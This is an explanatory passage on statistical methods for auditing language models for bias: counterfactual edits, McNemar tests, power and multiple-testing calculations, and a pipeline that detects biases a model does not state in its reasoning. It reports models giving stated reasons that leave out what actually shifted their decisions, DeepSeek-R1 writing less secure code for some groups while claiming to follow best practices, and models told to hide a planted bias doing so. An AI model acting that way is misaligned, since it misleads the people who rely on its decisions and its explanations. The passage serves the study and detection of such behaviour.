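A model may change its decision after an edit simply because the text is different. To find out how often this happens, an auditor can make control edits, which change the text but keep the attribute under test and everything that should affect the decision the same.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, showed why this is necessary. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job posting. For each posting, the researchers took the top-ranked résumés, changed the first name on each one to suggest a different race or gender, and counted how many dropped out of the top group:

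exclusion = top-n résumés that fall below rank n after the edit / n

For the top five, exclusion averaged about 46%. The control edits had nearly as large an effect, so this figure doesn't by itself show severe discrimination. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced a name with another from the same group, such as one White woman's name with another, the exclusion rate was very similar. They had matched the names by frequency in a large collection of text, so rarity is an unlikely explanation. Ten small typing errors also pushed résumés out of the top group, as did replacing line breaks with spaces. The line-break change led Mistral's embedding model to exclude 73% of its top five.

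These models don't write answers or make decisions as chat models do, and chat models may vary less when names change. But the same reasoning applies to both. An auditor who counted only the changes after replacing White names with Black names would attribute them to race, when they largely reflected a general sensitivity to names.

The direction of the changes helps to separate bias from general instability. Instability alone should move résumés up about as often as down, whichever group the new name belongs to. With Mistral's model, however, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of résumés from the top five, while the opposite change removed 28%, so the model ranked men higher in addition to being unstable. In three of the four models, the gender asymmetry favored women.

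Averaging the differences over many pairs cancels random changes, but not changes caused by the edit itself. Suppose an auditor adds a line about a Black professional society to only one copy of a résumé. The model may rate that copy higher because it lists one more activity. Adding a neutral line of similar length instead, as a control, would reveal this. A better design includes an extra line in both versions. When Karvonen and Marks tested whether models infer race from a candidate's college, every résumé listed membership in an alumni network, and only the name of the college varied.

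### When the quality of the work shifts

Every effect so far has appeared in a number or a choice. The same method can also detect whether a model does worse work for some people than for others, if the auditor can measure the quality of the work.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied the instruction that came before them. For example, they might tell the model that it was writing code for a financial institution, or for an organisation based in Taiwan or run by Uyghurs. They used 121 variants and ran each task five times with each variant, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model scored the security of the resulting programs from 1 to 5. On 85 responses that a person had also scored,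 it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable programs 19% of the time when nothing was added to the instruction, and 27.2% of the time when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The company describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the figures work out to 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

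In one case, the model wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, while assuring the user that it followed "PayPal's best practices". A security expert could find these flaws but could not tell from this program alone whether bias had caused them, because the model wrote insecure code for nearly one task in five anyway.

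The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than the size of the whole experiment suggests. CrowdStrike ran each variant 250 times, so the 27.2% rate represents 68 programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would produce. The Tibet result is also the most striking example from a large number of variants. The comparison changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A cleaner comparison would use the same industrial control system in both prompts and change only its location, from Tibet to the United States. CrowdStrike's list of variants includes neutral countries and industries that could be used for such comparisons, but the published comparison does not use them.

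CrowdStrike does not know what caused the effect but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. One guess is that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values led it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which then affected its code. The model did leave visible traces in other cases. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after calling the group sensitive in its reasoning, and those refusals could have led someone to check the code it did write.

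Seshadri and colleagues found a subtler change in quality when they asked chat models to summarise résumés and compared the summaries on features such as reading ease and positive tone. When they changed the candidates' apparent race, Mixtral 8x7B's summaries differed significantly in about 17% of the comparisons. Changing the gender made almost no difference in any model.

### What an edit really changes

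A name can suggest more than race, so employers might have avoided applicants named Lakisha because they thought the name signalled a poor background. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records that gave the education of mothers who had chosen each name. They found little relation between a name's social background and its callback rate. They also reasoned that if employers were worried about class, a good address should help African-American applicants more than White ones, but it did not help them more. Seshadri and colleagues still warn that names can signal age, class and region, and that it is hard to vary only one of these.

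An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by stating the attribute, as Lerman and Dover did, but this makes the text less natural. Few people would list a friend's age, gender and religion when explaining that the friend needs a loan, and a model may respond to the oddness of the list or to the implication that religion is relevant. Other edits can describe people who hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with decades of experience. Models might treat such cases differently from cases that come up in normal use.

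Auditors can reduce this problem but not remove it. Karvonen and Marks used colleges to signal race, comparing Howard with Georgetown and Morehouse with Emory. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black institutions, and the colleges in each pair are in the same city and have broadly similar standing. The models still favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks concede that the colleges differ in other ways, but the gap shrank when they edited the models' internal signals of race. A result that holds for names, colleges and explicit statements is more convincing than one that appears with only one of them.

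Another objection is that no edit, however careful, could isolate race. The idea that race can be isolated also appears in the law. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supports his causal theory of discrimination with a court decision that depended on how the employer would have treated an otherwise identical worker of another race (Phenomenal World, 2019). *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that this way of thinking gets both race and discrimination wrong.

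She holds that race is a social category, built up through slavery, segregation and other institutions, and not a feature like freckles that a person could have or lack without changing in any other way. Because of this history, race affects the meaning of everything else on a résumé. If two applicants list a high-school diploma, an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school. A researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly White school or from an integrated one, but either diploma would lead the employer to infer different things about a Black applicant and a White one. Likewise, a man and a woman who apply for a job in identical skirts differ in more than their sex.

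Kohler-Hausmann thinks these experiments can still provide valuable evidence of discrimination, but only because people already agree that applicants with such credentials deserve equal treatment. In her view, this moral judgment makes the results evidence of discrimination, though researchers credit the experimental design.

One reply is that the experiment changes the employer's perception of race, not race itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists this as one of three main responses to the problem, along with treating race as a bundle of separate components and giving up counterfactual methods. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe it as the predominant view in research on causal inference. They point out that if the effect of perceived race is equated with discrimination, such studies could establish or discredit claims in court.

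The reply works better for language models than for employers. The text of a résumé is the screening model's only information about a candidate, and the auditor controls every word of it. The average effect of replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" is therefore well defined, even without settling what race is. If the new name changes how the model interprets the diploma, that change is part of the effect, not a flaw in the measurement.

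Kohler-Hausmann's argument still limits what an auditor can call the result. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only names because they thought that membership of a minority organisation would convey more than race. Seshadri and colleagues tested changing names alone and changing extracurricular activities as well. Changing the activities too raised exclusion by a further 16 percentage points on average for changes from White to Black, but by only 3 points in the other direction. Neither result can be called *the* effect of race, because real applicants differ in names, activities and many other ways. An auditor has to say which words changed and argue separately why those words should not have mattered to the job.

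## How many answers it takes to see a small shift

Detecting a bias takes many pairs, and the number needed rises steeply as the bias gets smaller. An auditor can calculate this number in advance. An audit that uses far fewer pairs will probably find nothing, even if the bias is there.

### Counting the pairs that flip

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 pairs of loan applications. The two applications in each pair differ only in the applicant's religion, A or B. In 900 pairs, the model makes the same decision on both. In 65 pairs, it approves only the applicant of religion A, and in the other 35 only the applicant of religion B.

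The last 100 are discordant pairs, on which the model reaches opposite decisions. The effect size is the average effect of changing the religion, which is (65 − 35) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

If religion made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how far the split is from even:

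McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction, so the statistic is 30² / 100 = 9. If there were no bias, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. This probability is called the p-value. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a statistic above 3.84. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same formula to 17 models to check whether they handled questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and in English.

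The 900 pairs with matching decisions don't appear in the formula, so a large audit can still contain little evidence. If only five pairs are discordant and all five favour A, the exact p-value is 6.25%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Auditors often use the exact version of the test when numbers are small, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compared several versions and found that the exact one was considerably less likely to detect a real effect than the standard one.

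Discordant pairs can also reveal a bias that barely shows in the averages. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, and swapped the countries of the user and the other party. The average refusal rates for the two versions differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. They then looked only at requests where the swap changed a model's response, and calculated (b − c) / (b + c), which would be 0.3 in the loan example. Averaged across models and ignoring direction, this imbalance was 0.14 larger than chance would produce. When they swapped two neutral countries instead, the imbalance was almost exactly what chance would produce, so the method itself did not create the excess.

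### How many pairs a bias of a given size needs

The false-positive rate is the probability that a test reports a bias when there is none. The auditor chooses it, usually 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a bias of a given size if the bias exists, and 80% is a common target. For McNemar's test, the number of pairs that achieves both is approximately

pairs needed = (z₁ × √D + z₂ × √(D − d²))² / d²

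D is the share of pairs that are discordant and d is the effect size, both written as fractions. z₁ is 1.96 for a false-positive rate of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. In the loan example, D is 0.10 and d is 0.03:

(1.96 × 0.3162 + 0.84 × 0.3148)² / 0.0009 ≈ 870 pairs

| Effect size | Pairs favouring A | Pairs favouring B | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6.5% | 3.5% | 870 |
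| 2 points | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1,960 |
| 1 point | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7,850 |

Detecting a bias one third as large takes about nine times as many pairs. An auditor who tested only 200 pairs would have a 27% chance of detecting the 3-point bias.

Without pairs, the auditor would have to compare applicants of religion A with different applicants of religion B. If the approval rates are 51.5% and 48.5%, the calculation becomes

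answers needed in each group = (z₁ + z₂)² × (0.515 × 0.485 + 0.485 × 0.515) / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

The unpaired comparison needs about 8,700 answers in total, compared with 1,740 for the 870 pairs. It needs more because the applicants also differ in income, debts and other factors that affect a loan, and these differences obscure the effect of religion.

An auditor can still lose this advantage in the analysis. Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-point preference for minority religions with McNemar's test, which is for paired data, and got a p-value of about one in a million. But they calculated the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) with a formula meant for two unrelated groups, and got 0.4 to 7.0 points. The p-value from the paired test implies a narrower interval of about 2.2 to 5.2 points. The same mismatch helps explain why 17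 of the 52 biases they detected had intervals that included zero.

Ratings need a slightly different calculation. The auditor subtracts one rating from the other in each pair and finds the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how widely they spread around their average:

pairs needed = (z₁ + z₂)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

For a shift of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of 1, this gives 785 pairs. These numbers are realistic for the trust ratings in the opening example, where random draws alone would produce a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, given the probabilities of answering 6, 7 or 8.

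### Testing a hundred attributes

If an auditor tests 100 attributes at the 5% level and none of them matters, about five will still appear to matter. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran 720 McNemar tests on whether models answered exam questions differently when given personas of different sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Five differences were significant, and only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

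The simplest such correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of tests. With 100 attributes, each test uses a limit of 0.05% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The stricter limit raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.48, so detecting the 3-point bias takes about 2,070 pairs per attribute instead of 870, or 207,000 instead of 87,000 for all 100. If the auditor applies the correction but collects only 870 pairs per attribute, the power falls from 80% to about 25%.

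Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported biases. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Martorell and colleagues used, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05%, the second with 0.10%, the third with 0.15% and so on. It finds the last p-value below its limit and reports the biases with that p-value or a smaller one.

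Suppose that 10 of the 100 attributes have a 3-point effect, the other 90 have none, and the auditor tests each with 870 pairs. On average, the methods would give approximately these results:

| Method | Real biases found (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 4.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4 | 0.2 |
| Bonferroni | 2.5 | 0.05 |

Benjamini-Hochberg is better suited to a first search, because the auditor can retest whatever the search finds. Bonferroni is safer if even one false accusation would do serious harm. Either correction works only if the auditor counts every test, including those with no significant result. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore applies its corrections to all the comparisons between models, "not just the subset a user might otherwise be tempted to report".

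Strict limits also tend to inflate the measured size of the biases that pass them, because when power is low, a real bias often passes only when chance has made it look larger than it is. Arcuschin and colleagues nevertheless describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, on the grounds that their strict tests suppress borderline results. Kaplan (2026) gives an example of inflation in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In a small preliminary run across seven types of behaviour, one of the clearest changes after harmful training was a drop of about 18 points in how often a model declined to expand its own resources. When Kaplan wrote new questions for that behaviour, the drop was 12 points. Testing on fresh prompts is the simplest way to check the size of a bias that was picked out because it looked large.

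### Testing in stages

Some biases are clear after a few hundred pairs, so running the full number for every attribute is wasteful. But an auditor who checks after each batch and stops at the first p-value below 5% has several chances of a false alarm. With four equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 12.6%.

O'Brien-Fleming limits solve this by demanding very strong evidence at the start and relaxing the requirement as the data accumulates:

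limit for the p-value = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the fraction of the planned pairs that the auditor has used so far, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For four equal stages and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, z is 2.02 and the limits are about 0.005%, 0.4%, 1.9% and 4.3%. Because the final limit is close to 5%, the auditor has to plan only about 2% more pairs than for a single test.

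Arcuschin and colleagues use the same formula but keep z at its value for a single test. With four stages and an intended overall false-positive rate of 5%, z would be 1.96 and the actual rate would be nearly 6%. They also drop an attribute once its simulated chance of becoming significant falls below 1%. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the resources needed to test every attribute in full.

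Some newer methods don't require the stages to be fixed in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on e-values, which are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 if there is no bias. An auditor who reports a bias only when a suitable running e-value reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how often they check it. This holds even if they use earlier results to decide what to test next. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends this kind of test to many streams of data at once.

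### Sources of error in language models

Kaplan measured random variation with what he calls a null test, in which the same unchanged model answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, but the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the questions about self-interest. In 2 of 40 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, as expected by chance. An auditor of loan decisions could run the same test with pairs of identical applications. One unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between server sessions, so running both versions of each application on the same server at about the same time is safer.

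*Wording.* The size of a bias can depend on how the auditor phrases the task. In Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulations show that confidence intervals that ignore such choices become less reliable as the number of test items grows. The intervals keep narrowing, but the error from having used one particular prompt stays the same. In a counterfactual pair, both versions have the same wording, so anything that raises or lowers approval equally for A and B cancels. A change in the bias itself does not cancel, as when company details widened the racial gap in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test. For a bias that varies with wording,

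variance of the estimate = variance between wordings / number of wordings + remaining variance / number of pairs

If the bias varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, an audit that uses one wording could easily misestimate the average bias by 4 points, however many applications it includes. With ten wordings, the corresponding error falls to about 1.3 points.

*Related prompts.* Rewriting each of 87 applications in ten ways produces 870 pairs, but the ten versions of one application will tend to give similar results. The number of independent pairs to which they are equivalent is

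equivalent pairs = total pairs / (1 + (versions per application − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.2 between versions of the same application, the 870 pairs provide only about as much information as 310 independent pairs. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that ignoring this kind of grouping can make results look three times as precise as they are. Very large audits are especially prone to this mistake. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which has about 2 billion data points, avoids the mistake by averaging all the results for each person, organisation or other entity before testing for differences.

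*Errors by a judge.* If the model writes free text instead of a yes or no, the auditor may need another model to classify the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how its mistakes change the result:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

For loans, sensitivity is the share of approvals that the judge recognises as approvals, and specificity is the share of rejections it recognises as rejections. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a true difference of 3 points appears as 1.8 points. If the share of discordant pairs stayed the same, the auditor would need about 2.8 times as many pairs to detect the difference. In practice, the judge's independent mistakes on the two answers create more discordant pairs, so the auditor needs even more pairs. Lee and colleagues correct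 for the judge's errors by comparing its labels with people's labels on a separate set of answers.

These calculations assume that the judge is equally accurate for both groups. If it recognised 90% of approvals for religion A but only 86% for religion B, it would create a 2-point gap at a true approval rate of 50%, even if the model treated both groups alike. More pairs would make this false result look more certain. Checking the judge against human labels separately for each group would reveal the problem, but ruling out a difference this small takes many labels.

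Estimates of how much the judge matters differ, partly because studies measure different things. In Messing's test of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the estimated average. Kaplan found that the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons between two versions of a model. Messing was estimating an absolute rate. Kaplan used the same judge for both versions, so the judge's consistent errors mostly cancelled. An audit with counterfactual pairs is closer to Kaplan's case, as long as the judge treats both groups alike.

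### Reading the probabilities behind the answers

Auditors can often save most of the work by reading the model's probabilities instead of its answers, because random sampling contributes so much error. For example, the loan results above could arise if 80% of applications were clear-cut, with the model always making the same decision whatever the applicant's religion. Suppose that in the other 20%, it approves applicants of religion A 57.5% of the time and applicants of religion B 42.5% of the time. Random draws would then produce 6.6% of pairs favouring A and 3.6% favouring B, almost the same split as before.

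An auditor who can read the probabilities sees a 15-point gap in every borderline application. A sample of 40 pairs has an 84% chance of including at least six borderline ones. If both directions were equally likely, six gaps would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. An auditor who saw only the sampled decisions would need close to 1,000 pairs for the same power.

When the probabilities are unavailable, an auditor can estimate them by asking each question several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers typically caused more noise than the choice of questions. For a programming test with 164 questions, he estimates that an ordinary comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.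 In the loan example, asking about each application ten times would reduce the number of pairs needed from nearly 900 to about 120, but increase the number of answers from about 1,800 to 2,300. Repeated asking therefore makes sense mainly when good pairs are hard to write.

Always taking the most probable answer can exaggerate or hide a shift, as with the trust ratings, so it is not a substitute. In the loan example, the measured effect would rise from 3 to 20 points. If the borderline probabilities were 70% and 55%, it would disappear. Miller therefore advises against removing the randomness to reduce noise, unless the auditor wants to study the model in that setting.

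Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, measured both effects in six decision models, which return a probability for each option so that software can act on the top one. In five of them, describing a person as a woman instead of a man significantly raised the probability of a favourable answer, by an average of at most 1.5 percentage points. The same change altered the top answer in only 1% to 3.5% of pairs. One model, Jev, also changed its top answer on 1.4% of identical requests, so some of its changes were noise. Havinga recommends reading a model's output the same way the application does. The probabilities are better for discovering a bias, while the top answers show how it would affect people if the software acts on those answers.

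An average can also hide a bias when many of the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that many of its requests led to near-certain answers, so it also reported results for requests whose average probability of a yes was between 5% and 95%. Among these, the largest gender gap for GPT-3.5 was about 10.6%. A judge's choice can likewise stay the same when its probabilities shift. In one coding comparison in *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a biasing phrase attached to the wrong solution lowered the judge's probability for the right one to 59%, but the judge still chose it.

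Many commercial services don't give users the probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability to read, because its answer depends on the reasoning it happens to generate. Even when a model answers directly, its probabilities may not match its written answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that the two matched closely over 100 runs, but Havinga cites other research in which they often disagreed. Checking a sample of written answers is worthwhile before relying on the probabilities alone.

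Other tests compare whole distributions of answers, so the answers don't have to be yes or no. *Detecting Subtle Biases* (Bali, Farsi and colleagues, 2026) used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels to see how large a difference chance would produce. The paper found biases related to characteristics such as education and political ideology in 12 models. For free text, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares how similar the answers are in meaning before and after a change to the prompt. Auditors still have to interpret any difference found this way, because answers can change in meaning without favouring anyone.

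### Significance and importance

A small p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the bias is large. With about 87,000 pairs, 10% of them discordant as before, an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 percentage points. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that a conventional test on a large enough dataset will flag any nonzero difference, including differences that regulators permit.

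The effect size and its confidence interval are more useful for judging importance. For the 1,000 loan pairs, the interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. If a bank used the model for 100,000 applications like these, a 3-point effect would mean 3,000 more approvals with all applicants from religion A than with all from religion B. The same effect could matter little in film recommendations, where a wrong decision does less harm.

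### Showing that a bias is small or absent

Suppose an auditor tests 200 pairs and finds 11 that favour religion A and 9 that favour religion B. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from about −3.4 to +5.4 points. The 3-point bias is well inside that range, so the audit has not shown that the model is unbiased.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable effect, and concludes that the bias is smaller than this only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the test checks each side separately at the 5% level. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* considers this the appropriate standard for regulators, since a firm then needs evidence of fairness to pass and can't pass just by collecting too little data to reveal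 a problem.

For a model with no bias, the number of pairs needed is approximately

pairs needed = (1.645 + 1.28)² × D / margin²

With 10% of pairs discordant, reaching 80% power takes about 2,140 pairs for a margin of 2 points and 8,560 for a margin of 1 point. It takes more pairs if the model has a small but acceptable bias. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables for a similar problem, checking that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. Its formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives 80% power on each side separately but only about 60% on both together, so the numbers in the tables should be almost 40% higher. The paper also audits 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, none of which had stated a numerical margin in advance.

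An auditor who sees the result before choosing a margin can always choose one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins calculated from the data "exclusion bounds", which rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence. Reporting such a bound is still much more informative than reporting that the auditor found no significant bias. In the 200-pair audit, it would show that the data rule out only effects larger than about 4.7 points.

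An equivalence test covers only the average difference across the audit, so a model with a narrow bias can pass it. If a model favoured religion A by 50 points on 1% of applications and treated religions equally on the rest, the average difference would be 0.5 points. With enough pairs, the model would pass a test with a margin of 1 point.

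## Whether the stated reasons mention the bias

Counterfactual pairs can show that an attribute shifts a model's decisions, but detecting a small shift may take thousands of answers. Reading the model's chain of thought takes much less work, but it works only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the decision.

### Influence without a stated reason

An unverbalized bias is an attribute that shifts the decision but that the model does not cite as a reason in its chain of thought. Arcuschin and colleagues, who ran the loan experiment with religious affiliation, turned this into two conditions that software can check. The attribute must have a statistically significant effect across many counterfactual pairs, and the model must seldom cite it on the discordant pairs, where the decision changed:

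citation rate = discordant pairs in which a response cites the attribute / all discordant pairs

They set the limit at 30%.

A model cites an attribute when it uses that attribute to justify its decision. If the model notes that the applicant is Hindu while summarising the application, and never returns to the subject, it has mentioned religion but not cited it.

A dismissal, such as a remark that religion was not a factor, is harder to classify. Arcuschin and colleagues count it as a citation, so a bias does not count as unverbalized if the stated reasons regularly deny it. The remark shows that the model registered the attribute, which might prompt a reader to check for bias. But if the decision still shifts with religion, the remark is false, and a reader who trusts it is worse off than with no remark at all.

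In the experiments, GPT-5-mini classified each response by whether it cited the attribute. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5-mini matched their consensus on 84. It tended to mark citations where the researchers found none, for example by treating any discussion of work history as a preference for experience. Such errors mostly remove real biases from the results instead of adding false ones. Most attributes had citation rates far above or far below the 30% limit, so its exact value matters less.

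### How the search works

The method is a pipeline, a program that runs a series of steps without human help:

1. *Proposing attributes.* The pipeline sorts the inputs for a task into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs, but none of the tested model's answers, and lists attributes that might sway a "malicious or biased human". For each one, it writes an instruction for adding the attribute and another for removing it.
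2. *Writing pairs.* GPT-4.1-mini follows both instructions to produce two versions of each input.
3. *Checking the edits.* GPT-5.2 looks at up to 100 pairs per attribute and rates from 1 to 5 how well each pair isolates it. The attribute survives if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
4. *Dropping what the model says openly.* The tested model answers unedited inputs. If it cites an attribute in more than 30% of its answers, the pipeline drops that attribute.
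5. *Testing the rest.* The model decides on both versions of 200 inputs, then on larger batches. The pipeline drops attributes that the model cites on more than 30% of discordant pairs, and applies McNemar's test in stages with a Bonferroni correction.

The check on the edits removed 42% of the candidate biases. One of them was age in the hiring task, because the edits that made applicants older also gave them longer careers. The pipeline's results therefore contain no evidence either way about age bias in hiring. Résumé length also failed the check, because the longer versions listed more achievements.

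### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés for a software job at Meta, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Their pipeline reported 52 unverbalized biases, which shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. The experiments cost about $5,000, or $97 per reported bias.

There were fewer than 52 distinct biases, because the pipeline often found the same bias through several different edits. In hiring, for instance, it counted six ways of signalling gender as separate biases, including pronouns, first names and phrases such as "male Director". Every gender bias it reported favoured women, and every bias about race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. These included the hiring biases that Karvonen and Marks had first found by hand in the same résumés. The pipeline had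 some help in rediscovering them, because o3 was instructed to look for protected attributes.

Three of the findings were less predictable:

| Attribute | Where it was unverbalized | Shift (points) | In other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish ability | Hiring: QwQ-32B | +4.0 | No significant effect on loans |
| Proficient English | Loans: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5, +4.8, +2.1 | +21.5 in hiring, but cited in 79% of responses |
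| Formal tone | Loans: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | +3.3, +4.4 | No significant effect in hiring |

A model's stated reasons can reveal the influence of an attribute in one task but not in another. An auditor who read the hiring decisions would soon notice that English affected the model's choices, but in the loan decisions Gemma 3 12B cited English on only 1% of discordant pairs.

The finding about tone may partly reflect differences in the applications' content. In one published pair, the casual applicant wants a loan to "just relax and have some great times" on vacation, while the formal applicant wants to take the family on vacation. Gemma 3 27B rejected the first and approved the second, but a family trip might seem a better reason to borrow regardless of tone.

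The researchers repeated the test with French, German and Mandarin to find out whether the Spanish effect was a preference for languages in general. In 200 pairs per language, Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, depending on the model. French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0 points, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests the models responded partly to the ethnic associations of Spanish. But the evidence is weak because no result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers did not run this control on QwQ-32B, the one model with the original bias.

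One run of the pipeline can also miss biases that another finds. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline reported a gender bias every time, biases about English and tone four times, and a bias about minority ethnicity only twice.

### One sentence about religion

Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority religions in loan decisions meets both conditions. Its p-value is far below the corrected limit of roughly 0.06%, and its citation rate of 12.4% is well under 30%.

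The 12.4% citation rate may understate how often Claude cited religion when it affected the answer. The effect size and p-value imply about 350 discordant pairs, of which roughly 220 favoured the minority religion and 130 the majority one. Random inconsistency could explain about 260 of these, split evenly between the two directions, but religion must have caused at least the other 90 or so. Where chance caused the difference, an explanation that left out religion was accurate. The citation rate corresponds to about 43 pairs. If all of these were among the 90 that religion caused, Claude cited religion in nearly half of the cases where it mattered.

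The same calculation gives a much clearer answer for ethnicity. Claude approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6.0 percentage points more often, but cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of responses to discordant pairs. These figures imply about 150 discordant pairs, with roughly 120 favoring the minority applicant and 30 favoring the other. Even if every citation came from a pair where ethnicity changed the decision, Claude would have cited it in only about 3% of those pairs.

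In one example, a janitor applying for a loan reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called this "exceptionally high for a janitor", flagged possible fraud and rejected the loan. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. A reader who saw only the rejection might have seen it as sensible caution.

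### Why a third of the intervals include zero

Only 35 of the 52 biases, or 67%, have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although each bias passed a test far stricter than the usual 5% level. As with religion, the cause is an unpaired interval for paired data. Arcuschin and colleagues used the Agresti-Caffo method, which adds a few artificial observations to each group and then treats the two groups as independent. Apart from that small adjustment, the two approaches use these variances:

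variance for independent groups = (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n

variance for pairs = (D − d²) / n

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates for the two versions, n is the number of pairs, D is the share of discordant pairs and d is the effect size. The first formula includes all the variation between applicants, while the second includes only the differences within pairs.

For QwQ-32B's 4-point preference for Spanish, the published interval is 0.3 to 7.7 points, which barely excludes zero. The paired test's p-value, which is below one in a million, implies a narrower interval of about 2.4 to 5.6 points. For smaller effects, the published interval's extra width is often enough to include zero. Intervals that matched the test would exclude zero for every reported bias, so the 17 published intervals that include it are not evidence of false alarms.

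### Biases the researchers planted

Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B to check whether the pipeline could find hidden ones. They chose 20 attributes from the loan task and wrote system prompts instructing the model to favour or disfavour applicants with each one. In the secret version, they told the model to keep the attribute out of its reasoning, and in the overt version they told it to discuss the attribute openly.

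The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), always in the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 overt ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini misclassified related terms in ordinary financial reasoning as citations of the bias.

These biases were much easier to detect than natural ones. The secret prompts told the model to "always" approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, whereas the natural biases shifted approval rates by a few points. The attributes also came from the pipeline's own list, so the experiment could not test whether o3 would have thought of them. The 85% figure is best read as a check that the later steps work when the effect is large.

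A separate experiment shows that a model can easily leave out an influence when told to. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to political propositions as a radical Republican. Its rate of agreement rose by 32 points, and 48% of the responses mentioned the role. When the prompt also told the model to conceal the role, agreement rose by 39 points and none of the responses mentioned it.

### A talkative model and a plausible proxy

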